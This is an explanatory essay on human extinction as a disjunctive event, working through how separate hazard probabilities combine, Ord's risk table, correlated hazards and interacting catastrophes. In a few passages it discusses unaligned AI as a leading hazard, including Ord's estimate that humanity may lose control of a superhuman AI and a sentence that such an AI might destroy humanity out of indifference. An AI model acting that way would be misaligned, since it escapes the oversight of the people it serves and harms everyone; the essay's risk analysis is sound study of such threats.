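# Human extinction as a disjunctive event: how many separate causes make up the total risk

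## The claim and where it comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the extinction of humanity in the next century would be "a disjunctive event", meaning that any one of many causes could bring it about. He made the claim in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a chapter on errors of reasoning in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic. The book covers dangers including supervolcanoes, biotechnology, nuclear terrorism, nanotechnology and AI. According to Yudkowsky, any of the gravest dangers in the book could cause extinction, and so could something that none of the contributors had foreseen. Extinction here means the death of every human being.

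The three-sentence remark was already in Yudkowsky's 2006 draft. It closes a passage on psychology in which Yudkowsky reports that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. Yudkowsky adds that a list of alternatives makes an awkward prophecy.

In logic, a disjunctive event happens if at least one of several conditions holds, while a conjunctive event happens only if all of them hold. A car's failure to start is disjunctive because a flat battery, an empty tank or a burned-out starter motor is enough to cause it. Starting is conjunctive because it requires a charged battery, fuel and a working motor. A driver who finds that the battery is sound therefore cannot yet conclude that the car will start. Ruling out every fault on a mechanic's list does not guarantee it either, since the car may have a fault that is not on the list, such as a damaged cable.

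Humanity's survival is like the car starting, because people have to come through every hazard and any one of them is enough to cause extinction. A hazard is any kind of cause that could lead to extinction, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky left the matter there. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Several hazards each have a non-negligible probability of causing human extinction this century.
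2. These hazards do not overlap so much that the largest one covers the rest.
3. The list of hazards is incomplete.
4. So the total risk, meaning the probability that extinction happens from any cause within the period, is greater than the risk from any one hazard, and greater than the risk from all the listed hazards together.
5. So assessment and spending should aim at the total.

The fourth line follows by arithmetic. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never smaller than the chance of either, and it is larger than the chance of the first if the second might happen without it. So if there are several distinct hazards, and an unlisted cause might strike where the listed ones do not, the total risk is larger than the risk from any one listed hazard. The difference may be small, though. If one hazard had a 10% chance of causing extinction and everything else together added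 0.01 percentage points, the conclusion would still be true, but a planner could safely ignore it.

Whether several hazards each have a non-negligible chance of killing everyone is an empirical question, and people disagree wildly about the answer. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years, which range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. If estimates near the bottom of that range were right for every hazard, the total risk would still be tiny.

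Whether causes overlap is also an empirical question, and overlap is easy to miss because causes with different names look separate. The philosopher John Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, counted computers among the main threats of the near future, partly because they control nuclear weapons. A nuclear war set off by a computer fault would belong under both computers and nuclear war, and counting it twice would overstate the total risk.

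At other times, one hazard has so outweighed the rest that nobody estimated the total risk. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The precipice* that during the Cold War, concern about humanity's survival was expressed almost entirely as concern about nuclear war, and philosophers wrote about "nuclear ethics". To people who saw the world that way, an estimate for all hazards combined would have added little to an estimate of the risk from nuclear war. The disjunctive argument has force only when the risk is spread over several causes, and how widely it is spread can change from one decade to the next.

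The claim that the list of causes is incomplete is empirical but unusual, because anyone who names a missing cause adds it to the list. The evidence has to come from how often earlier lists turned out to have left something out.

The aim of reducing the total risk rests on a value judgement as well as calculation: whether humanity dies out matters far more than the cause. It also depends on what money can achieve, because there may be no known way to reduce a large hazard. Bostrom and Cirkovic make the practical case in their introduction. They argue that attention is scarce, and that people who consider dangers one at a time may fix on the one or two that have caught the public imagination, or adopt a precaution that reduces one hazard but raises the overall risk. Issues in Science and Technology's *End of the world* describes an extreme example, the physicist Edward Teller's proposal to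 park a fleet of nuclear missiles in orbit, ready to destroy any asteroid that threatened the Earth. The proposal might look prudent if it were judged only as asteroid defence.

### Extinction and two wider events

Much of the literature is about existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes two ways of losing that potential while people live on. One is a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, and the other is a lasting dystopia.

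Global catastrophe is a broader category still. Bostrom and Cirkovic don't define it precisely, but they would count a disaster that caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, and not one that caused 10,000 deaths. By that standard, many global catastrophes have already happened, including the Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic and both world wars. Human extinction has no precedent, which is one reason its probability is so hard to estimate.

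The distinction between global catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction matters to the disjunctive argument because each has its own list of causes, so the total risk of one can't be used as the total for another. Nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, but it is uncertain whether it could kill everyone. A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction.

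Published figures still mix extinction risk with existential risk. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the research, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warns that he may use the two terms interchangeably. The review later calls Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe similar to the result of a 2008 survey on extinction by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. But extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than existential catastrophe as a whole over the same period. Yet the survey's estimate for extinction is 19%, while Ord's for all existential catastrophes is about 17%. The two estimates disagree by more than the small gap suggests, since Ord's also has to cover unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia.

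### How the lists grew

People have imagined the end of the world for millennia, but lists of natural and man-made causes of human extinction are recent. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, point out that until the second half of the twentieth century, the only mechanism scientists agreed could annihilate humanity was the slow running-down of the universe. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that fallout from hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, when the prevailing view was that global catastrophes did not occur. A few years later atmospheric scientists began to warn of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail worldwide. The first book-length factual survey, Isaac Asimov's *A Choice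 of Catastrophes* (1979), predates both the Alvarez hypothesis and the nuclear winter warnings.

Leslie's book *The End of the World* followed in 1996. Its catalogue has 23 numbered entries and a further group of "risks from philosophy". The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced it in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review for Times Higher Education. The catalogue includes nuclear war and disease, but also an unwillingness to rear children and annihilation by extraterrestrials. Leslie listed "something-we-know-not-what" twice.

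In the article of the same year, Leslie recalls that a survey of the dangers alone had suggested a risk of about 5% over five centuries. Leslie raised this to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which uses probability to argue that people should hesitate to believe they live exceptionally early in human history, as they would if humanity had a vast future. Most of Leslie's pessimism therefore came from this argument rather than from the number of dangers. In the book, Leslie put the chance of survival a little higher, at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell complained that Leslie had assessed many hazards but declined to combine them, although any actuary could work out a yearly risk of death from several causes.

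Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, came closer to adding up the separate risks. The paper ranks eleven ways in which intelligent life on Earth could come to a sudden end, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, runaway global warming last and a catch-all for the unforeseen seventh. Bostrom wrote that one way to estimate humanity's prospects is to give each specific failure a probability, add these up and subtract the sum from one. He did not do this calculation, but thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%. Beard and Torres date the field from this paper because it treated the threats together, whereas earlier writers had mostly taken up one at a time.

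A year later the cosmologist Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, a scientist's tour of much the same ground, and put the odds at no better than fifty-fifty that "our present civilization on Earth" would last until 2100. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave a separate estimate for each hazard as well as an overall one. The best-known totals compare as follows:

| Source | Estimate | Event | Period |
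|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, article | 40% | Extinction | Next 500 years |
| Leslie, book | About 30% | Extinction | Next 500 years |
| Bostrom | At least 25% | Existential catastrophe | None stated |
| Rees | At least 50% | End of present civilisation | To 2100 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | 19% | Extinction | To 2100 |
| Ord | About 1 in 6 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years |

Rees gives the highest estimate, but for the mildest event, the fall of civilisation. This is consistent with Ord's estimate because the survivors of a fallen civilisation can build another.

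ÓhÉigeartaigh is the most sceptical of these authors about individual causes. An asteroid ten kilometres across might kill everyone, but astronomers have tracked 95% of those wider than one kilometre, and the chance that any asteroid above that smaller size will hit in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause human extinction. A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy much of the ozone layer, but such events happen once every 250 to 500 million years. One group of researchers calculated from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that natural causes together carry an extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

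Human activity accounts for most of the risk in these estimates, and the evidence there is much weaker. One model of a nuclear war between Russia and the United States yields more than 5 billion deaths, mostly from famine, which is still well short of extinction. Climate change could cause drought and hunger on a vast scale, though Ord and others judge the direct risk of extinction very low. A natural pandemic would have to reach nearly every person on Earth and kill or sterilise nearly all of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how one could. An engineered pathogen might come closer, but experts disagree about the risk. One pair of researchers calls the likelihood of extinction "extremely low", while Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30. An AI system with superhuman abilities and aims that conflict with human ones might destroy humanity out of indifference. Particle-physics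 experiments could conceivably destroy the planet, although the most favoured theories imply zero risk.

ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that total extinction is "a very high bar", even for several of these hazards combined. This counts against the premise that many hazards each carry a real chance of killing everyone. With fewer serious candidates, the disjunctive argument has fewer risks to add together.

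The same review, however, also gives reason to think the list is incomplete. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those in known life and which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Neither Leslie nor Bostrom had named them, but both had a heading on genetic engineering that could include them. Whether mirror bacteria are a new hazard or a new example of an old one therefore depends on how broadly the list-maker draws the headings. The existing headings won't cover every future invention, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies nobody has yet developed may plausibly be the greatest direct risk.

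## How separate probabilities combine into a total

The total risk of human extinction this century depends on the probability that each hazard would cause it and on the probability that more than one of them would do so. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the list of hazards and the probability of each, yet reach different totals.

### The limits and the formula

With two hazards, A and B, the total is never smaller than the probability of either. Adding the two probabilities counts some futures twice, namely those in which both would be fatal, so the exact rule subtracts them once:

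P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is zero if A and B exclude each other and positive if they might both happen. So the total equals the sum of the separate probabilities only when the hazards are mutually exclusive, and is otherwise smaller. The same is true for more than two hazards. However the hazards are related, the total is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of all of them.

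Getting one number out of that range takes an assumption about overlap, and the simplest is independence. Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. The chance of surviving several independent hazards is the product of the chances of surviving each, and the total risk is whatever remains:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

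Yudkowsky's chapter mentions the case of seven events with a 10% probability each. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%, so the chance of at least one is 52%. Adding the probabilities gives 70%, which means that 0.7 of the seven events will happen on average. This average is higher than the chance of at least one because two or more events happen together about 15% of the time. The 52% also depends on independence. If the seven events always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 10%, and if no two could happen together, it would be 70%.

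Independence is a simplification, since something like a world war could raise several hazards at once, but it is a useful benchmark. It also shows when simply adding the probabilities is accurate enough. Two independent hazards of 1% each combine to 1.99%, only 0.01 percentage points less than their sum. For any set of independent hazards, the sum exceeds the total risk by at most half the square of the sum. A sum of 2% is therefore too high by at most 0.02 percentage points, and a sum of 20% by at most 2 points. The sum can be far too high even when each hazard is small, if there are many of them. A hundred independent hazards of 1% each add up to 100%, but the total risk is 63%.

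### Extinction happens only once

Humanity can go extinct only once. If one hazard kills everyone in 2050, a second hazard that would have done so in 2080 can no longer cause extinction. So "the probability that this hazard causes extinction" has two meanings. The stand-alone probability is the chance that the hazard would cause extinction if no other hazard did so first. The cause-specific probability is the chance that extinction happens and this hazard causes it.

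In a hypothetical set of 1,000 versions of the coming century, hazard A would be fatal to humanity in 200 and hazard B in 100. If the two are independent, both would be fatal in 20 versions, so humanity dies out in 280. The stand-alone probabilities, 20% and 10%, add up to 30%, which is more than the true total of 28% because the 20 shared versions are counted twice. In those versions, only the earlier hazard causes the extinction. If each comes first half the time, A causes 190 extinctions and B causes 90. The cause-specific probabilities are therefore 19% and 9%, which add up to 28%.

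Cause-specific probabilities always add up to the total, whether or not the hazards are independent, because each extinction counts under only one cause. However, each probability also depends on the other hazards. Eliminating hazard B, for example, would raise the cause-specific probability of A from 19% to 20%, even though A would be no more dangerous than before.

The actuaries whom Bracewell wanted Leslie to imitate have long dealt with this problem, which statisticians call competing risks. Everyone dies once, so if each death certificate names one underlying cause, the lifetime chances of dying from heart disease, cancer, accidents and everything else add up to 100%. But if nothing except cancer could kill a person, their chance of eventually dying from it might be close to 100%, and the same might be true of heart disease. Both figures can be right, but they add up to nearly 200%,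 which can't be the total chance of dying.

Stand-alone figures are also harder to check. A hospital can count the patients who died of cancer, but not how many of those who died of heart attacks would otherwise have died of cancer. Statisticians have to estimate that number, usually by assuming that the heart patients would have faced the same cancer risk as the survivors. Anyone estimating how likely a pandemic would have been to cause extinction if AI had not done so first needs a similar assumption.

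*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes a way to estimate total risk without double counting. The assessor first divides the risk into mutually exclusive threats, then judges the probability and danger of each. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that nobody in the field had yet done this well.

### From yearly rates to a century

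Estimates often come as a rate per year. Within a single year the chance of two separate extinction-level disasters is tiny, so the overlap hardly matters and the rates can simply be added. A hazard with a rate of 0.1% a year and another with a rate of 0.05% make 0.15% together. But multiplying by a hundred, to get 15% for the century, is slightly wrong, because humanity can die out in the sixtieth year only if it has survived the first fifty-nine. If the combined rate stays constant, the formula is:

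risk over t years = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the total risk for the century is 13.9%. Dividing this total between the two hazards in proportion to their rates gives cause-specific probabilities of 9.3% and 4.6%. Their stand-alone probabilities, 9.5% and 4.9%, add up to slightly more than the total. If a rate changes over time, the sum of its yearly rates replaces rate × t.

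The same formula can be used in reverse to set an upper limit on the extinction rate from how long a species has survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a combined rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would be about 10%, and they consider a rate below this likely. Over a century, the two rates give extinction probabilities of 0.7% and 0.1%. The limit applies to all natural causes together, including any that nobody has identified, so it does not require a list of causes. It does not cover risks from weapons or technologies that did not exist for most of those 200,000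 years.

Converting between periods can also change how published estimates compare. Michael Aird, a researcher who compiled a public database of such estimates in 2020, converted several of them to risks per century. Leslie's risk of 30% over five centuries becomes 6.9% per century, less than half of Ord's figure. Ord's 1 in 6 per century would become 60% over five centuries. These conversions assume that the risk per century stays constant, which Ord doesn't expect. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), he said he expected people either to bring the risk down or to fail to survive, and he thought the present period could last only a handful of centuries.

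### Ord's table

Ord's list in *The Precipice* is the fullest set of estimates by one author. It covers existential catastrophe over the hundred years to 2120. The entries below are as Aird copied them from the book, with each one's share of the sum added:

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | As a percentage | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 52.7% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 17.6% |
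| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | 10.5% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | Below 0.001% |
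| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% | Below 0.001% |

Ord's estimates for the individual risks add up to 19.0%. If they are stand-alone probabilities of independent hazards, the probability that at least one occurs is 17.8%. Ord gives the total as 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

Rounding is enough to explain the gap between the plain sum of Ord's estimates and his total of 1 in 6. The plain sum is 19.0%, or 1 in 5.3, which rounds to 1 in 5. If the hazards are independent, the total is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. Ord's estimates are too coarse to show whether he treated the hazards as roughly independent. If his unrounded figures for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks had been nearer 1 in 40, the plain sum would also have rounded to 1 in 6. The wording in Aird's database, existential catastrophe "as a result of" each hazard, fits cause-specific probabilities better,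 and those would have to add up exactly to the total.

Four of the eleven entries make up almost all of the total risk. The other seven, which include nuclear war, climate change and every natural hazard, add up to 0.3 percentage points, and the total would still round to 1 in 6 without them. AI alone accounts for more than half of the sum. The other ten entries add up to 9.0%, or combine to 8.7% if they are independent. On Ord's figures, the disjunctive argument therefore matters only moderately, since counting every hazard makes the risk about 1.8 times as large as counting AI alone.

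Most of the risk that remains after AI is also rather vague, with the "unforeseen" and "other" entries making up 59% of it. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) was surprised that Ord rated them about 33 and 20 times as dangerous as nuclear war, respectively. "Other" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. "Unforeseen" risks can't be named, so that entry needs a different sort of justification from the rest.

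Even a named heading can be unclear. Aird points out that "unaligned AI" might mean only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also include systems that obey a malicious owner or upset the balance between nuclear powers. The entries for AI and nuclear war may overlap if Ord meant the broad sense. If he meant the narrow one, the other kinds of AI disaster either belong under another entry or are missing from the table.

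The table also counts outcomes that people would survive, so its total is only an upper limit on Ord's figure for extinction. Public discussion has tended to overlook this distinction. Stern (2023) recounts in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* how Ord's figure made headlines when the book came out and later appeared in a speech by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh.

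Adding the probabilities of such different outcomes treats the outcomes as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, argues that this is usually reasonable, because permanent collapse and extinction are both far worse than a flourishing future, and the difference between them is small by comparison. It makes an exception for catastrophes that cause astronomical suffering. The problem hardly arises for a total that counts only extinction, since everyone is dead in each case.

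Ord discussed the figures again in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but did not replace them. He said that most were rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that none had "moved that far". He judged that the climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered. He judged that the nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia close to expiry. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction. The climate and nuclear risks contribute little to the total, so doubling the nuclear entry and halving the climate entry would raise the sum by only 0.05 percentage points.

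Changing the AI estimate would affect the total far more. In the 2020 interview, Ord broke the 10% down into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. A reader who now considers the first step practically certain, but keeps the 20%, would double the AI entry. The total would then rise to 27% if the other entries stay the same.

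### Whether the inputs can bear the sum

Four participants in an exercise called the Red Team Challenge spent seven weeks looking for faults in Ord's chapter on combining risks. In *A critique of The Precipice*, they praise its mathematics as "very solid" but object to the probabilities Ord puts into it. They argue that these probabilities rest on informed intuition and expert opinion, and that experts are prone to the same biases as everyone else. They also know of no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead, whereas Ord's estimates extend a hundred years ahead. They disagreed about whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

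Ord anticipated part of this, warning readers not to take the estimates as objective or precise. Ord meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird thought even this sounded too certain for such a subject, and suspected that for some hazards even the order of magnitude is still uncertain.

Ord allows that his estimates could be off by a factor of three either way. If only the AI entry is off by up to that much, the total could be anywhere from 12% to 36%, assuming independence. The total is 6% if every entry is three times too high and 47% if every entry is three times too low. A risk of 6% would still be alarming, so Ord's reply is a fair defence of the broad claim that the danger is serious. It gives much less support to the exact figure of 1 in 6, which looks more precise than the margin allows.

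A margin of "three times higher or lower" raises the total, even though it looks balanced. Suppose a forecaster thinks the AI risk is equally likely to be 3.3%, 10% or 30%. The middle value is 10%, but the probability to use in the formula is the average, 14.4%. Errors in the small entries also affect the total unevenly. If the nuclear risk is a hundred times smaller than Ord's 1 in 1,000, the sum falls by a tenth of a percentage point, but if it is a hundred times larger, the sum rises by almost ten points.

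People who have studied the same hazards disagree by much more than a factor of three. In Aird's database, James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of Ord's book, puts the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, while the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives 50% for AI. Replacing Ord's figures for these two hazards with Fodor's lowers Ord's total to 5.6%, nearly all of it from the "unforeseen" and "other" entries. Replacing only Ord's AI figure with Shlegeris's raises the total to 54%. Fodor considered only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and asked readers not to take his estimates very seriously, so the two AI figures are not exactly comparable. Even so, nobody can calculate a trustworthy total from a list like Ord's without first deciding what to believe about AI.

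Agreement between estimates would not prove much either, because, as Aird warns, many of the people in the database had probably seen each other's numbers. Estimates can also rest on different assumptions about how people will respond. Ord's figures allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and Ord thought they would have been about twice as high if those efforts stayed at their present level. Beard and colleagues, by contrast, generally read risk estimates as assuming that people will keep doing about as much as they do now. Adding estimates of both kinds would give a total that is not consistent with either assumption.

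When a group supplies the estimates, the median for the total risk can exceed the sum of the medians for the separate causes. In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 from eight causes and from all causes together. The median estimates were 5% each for AI and nanotechnology weapons, 4% for wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic and smaller amounts for the other four. These add up to 17.6%, but the median for the total was 19%. If one person gave consistent estimates for a complete list of causes, the total could never be larger than the sum. The sum may even have counted some of the risk twice, since "wars" presumably included nuclear wars, which had their own entry at 1%. The participants may have been allowing for causes outside the eight, but the gap could also be purely statistical. Beard and colleagues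 point out that combining the medians from separate questions can give a substantially different result from the median for the combined question.

Their review shows that weak inputs are common. Of the 66 sources they examined, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments. Every source on AI did so. They rated estimates by individuals as low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty, but high for ease of use, which probably explains why such estimates are popular.

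Models do not always help researchers estimate a risk. In one case, two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory work on more dangerous strains of influenza. The model multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would get past the safety measures. The researchers' estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

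Beard and colleagues also discuss fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace how a system could fail. Engineers join causes with "or" where any one of them is enough and with "and" where several must coincide, then calculate the probability of failure from the bottom up. The disjunctive argument corresponds to the top of such a tree, a single "or" with a hazard on each branch. Adding the lower branches shows the estimator's reasoning, so a critic can dispute one step instead of the final number. Beard and colleagues rated fault trees medium for rigour but low for handling uncertainty.

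The 2020 review's main recommendation is wider use of structured group methods such as the Delphi technique. A panel of experts answers questions in several rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and panellists with extreme views have to justify them before everyone answers again. When the review appeared, nobody had yet used the technique to quantify existential risk.

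## When the causes depend on one another

The risks from separate hazards are easiest to combine if the hazards are independent, but they may not be. Suppose two hazards each have a 10% chance of killing everyone this century. The total risk is 20% if they cannot both happen, 19% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together.

Real hazards often share causes. Suppose each of two hazards has a 19% chance of being fatal in a badly governed world and a 1% chance in a well-governed one. Suppose also that the two worlds are equally likely and that the hazards are independent within each. Each hazard then has a 10% chance of being fatal overall. The chance that at least one is fatal is 34.4% in the badly governed world and 2% in the well-governed one, for an average of 18.2%. The chance that both are fatal is 1.8%, compared with 1% if they were independent overall.

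Statisticians call this positive correlation. Neither hazard has to cause the other. Learning that one is fatal raises the probability of the other from 10% to 18%, simply because it is strong evidence of bad governance. With more hazards the effect is larger, as the same calculation for seven hazards of 10% each shows:

| Outcome | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of two | 19% | 18.2% |
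| Both of two | 1% | 1.8% |
| At least one of seven | 52% | 42% |
| Three or more of seven | 2.6% | 6.6% |

If each hazard's probability is fixed, positive correlation makes disasters more likely to occur in the same futures, which leaves more futures with none. This lowers the total risk when each hazard can kill everyone alone, because extinction can happen only once, but raises it when hazards kill everyone only in combination.

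Most real catastrophes probably lie in between. Suppose the two events are global catastrophes, each with a 10% chance of happening, and that either one alone has a 1% chance of killing everyone while the two together have a 20% chance. The risk of extinction is 0.38% if they are independent and 0.53% if they share a cause as above. An assessor who took each catastrophe separately would multiply 10% by 1% for each, add the results, and get 0.2%.

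Each percentage point that correlation adds to the probability of both catastrophes happening takes two points from the probability of exactly one happening. So if the two catastrophes are equally likely to cause extinction on their own, correlation raises the risk of extinction when both together are more than twice as likely to cause it as one alone, and lowers the risk when they are less than twice as likely.

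Dependence between hazards has a limited effect on the total risk when each hazard could cause extinction on its own. If the entries in Ord's table are stand-alone probabilities, his total must lie between 10% and 19%. It would be 10% if every other hazard would cause extinction only in futures where AI would too, and 19% if no two hazards would cause extinction in the same future. Disagreement about the risk from AI changes the total much more than dependence does.

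### How one catastrophe can make another worse

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) works through one such pair in detail. In its scenario, a government or coalition cools the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so the spraying has to continue. If it stops, the warming it was masking returns at around 2°C per decade, ten times the rate at the time of writing. People therefore have a strong reason to keep spraying. But a pandemic or a nuclear war could leave nobody able to do it, and the rapid warming would then hit a population that the first disaster had already weakened.

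The most likely survivors would be farming communities far from the original disaster. They might manage without fuel and fertiliser, as farmers did for most of history. Rapid warming would be harder to survive, because the right crop for a region might change every few years and the scientists who could have predicted this would be gone. Baum and colleagues call their account exploratory. They can't rule out extinction, but they think the survivors might also adapt and rebuild.

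The scenario needs a very large first catastrophe. If a broad coalition did the spraying, any member with the means could carry on alone, and Baum and colleagues judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been enough to stop it. If a single country did the spraying, a local collapse could end it, but other countries could restart it and phase it out slowly, so the second disaster would probably be survivable. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts this "termination shock" among the global catastrophic risks of geoengineering, but *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* notes that researchers still disagree about how serious and manageable it would be.

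Catastrophes can also partly cancel out. Baum and colleagues point out that a nuclear winter during a period of intense global warming would bring temperatures closer to normal. This relief might not last if the war also ended the spraying of cooling particles. Soot would first cool the planet sharply, then temperatures would shoot up as both the soot and the particles cleared.

Kareiva and Carranza, in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, make a broader case for worrying about interactions. They worry about separate stresses that strike together, and about damage that appears late and makes itself worse, as when warming releases carbon dioxide that causes more warming. They worry less about environmental damage when the harm is immediate and obvious, because they argue that people usually correct it. Britain, for example, quickly passed pollution controls after the London smog of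 1952 killed 12,000 people.

One example is the Indian power failure of 2012. A heatwave increased demand for irrigation and air conditioning, the grid failed, and more than 600 million people lost electricity, including for air conditioning, during the heat. Another is the loss of coral and oyster reefs, which protect coasts from storm surges. Acidifying seawater damages the reefs while climate change makes the storms stronger.

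These cases show that two stresses can do more damage together than studying them separately would suggest. But the cases are all regional, so they don't show that the damage could reach everyone. Kareiva and Carranza use "existential" for the end of civilisation rather than of the species, and call the probability of even that vanishingly small. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argues that ecosystems could fail badly enough to threaten humanity only after some worse catastrophe, such as a war or a bioweapon attack. On that view, ecological collapse might complete a human extinction that was already under way, but it adds little to the total risk.

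Luke Kemp and colleagues make a similar case about climate change in a 2022 paper that ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses. They call its worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored", partly because warming could worsen other threats as well as do direct harm. Failed harvests could drive people from their homes and start conflicts, and a government fighting a war is less able to contain an epidemic. A low estimate of the direct risk, such as Ord's 1 in 1,000, therefore doesn't settle how much climate change adds to the total. *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Beard, Holt and colleagues, proposes a framework for studying the indirect effects, but warns that nobody has a way to verify the common claim that climate change is an imminent threat to humanity.

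Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues extend the argument from particular pairs of hazards to the world economy and its institutions. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they think early researchers concentrated on hazards and neglected the vulnerability of societies and the ways a shock can grow as it spreads. A rise in food prices, for instance, may lead governments to ban exports, which pushes prices up further. Trade can also make small disasters rarer but simultaneous ones more likely. It normally protects people from famine, because a region with a bad harvest can buy food elsewhere, but if harvests fail in several major exporters in the same year, every country that relies on them goes short at once.

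Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment", which they think have taken the field away from best practice in climate science and disaster planning. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, in *A system under stress*, describe global risks as reinforcing one another and increasingly interconnected. The criticism is fair, since looking at one threat at a time made the 0.2% in the earlier example too low. But correcting the method requires an estimate of how deadly combinations of threats are, and hardly anyone has one for extinction.

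### Whether combinations could kill everyone

ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests that interacting stresses probably made some past mass extinctions worse. At the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, the climate warmed while the oceans acidified and lost oxygen. The asteroid at the end of the Cretaceous hit a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions in India. These examples may apply less to humans, because some of the interactions took thousands of years and none of the species that died out could store food or move crops.

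Martin Rees has pointed out that a catastrophe that cut off power and food supplies would soon make cities uninhabitable. Seth Baum makes a related objection to the upper limit on natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues inferred from humanity's long survival. Early humans survived eruptions and epidemics without depending on power grids or global trade, so their record doesn't show how the same events would interact with the fragile parts of modern life. This makes the limit a weaker guide to the risk of civilisation collapsing, but it matters less for extinction, because people who lost the grid and global trade would be closer to the position of the early humans who survived.

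ÓhÉigeartaigh takes combinations of threats seriously but still concludes that extinction is very hard to bring about, even with several threats at once. For some combinations, arithmetic is enough to support this. He gives the example of a world so damaged by nuclear war that it could not deflect an asteroid. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than the rarer one is to happen at all. The chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit this century is about 1 in 120,000, so the combination is at most that likely, however probable nuclear war may be. A combination matters only if both events are fairly likely or the first makes the second likely.

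ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction but could plausibly contribute to it alongside other factors. He also thinks a combination of factors is perhaps the most plausible way for an engineered pathogen to lead to extinction. Nuclear war would also probably not kill everyone, but it would badly damage the world's ability to deal with other threats.

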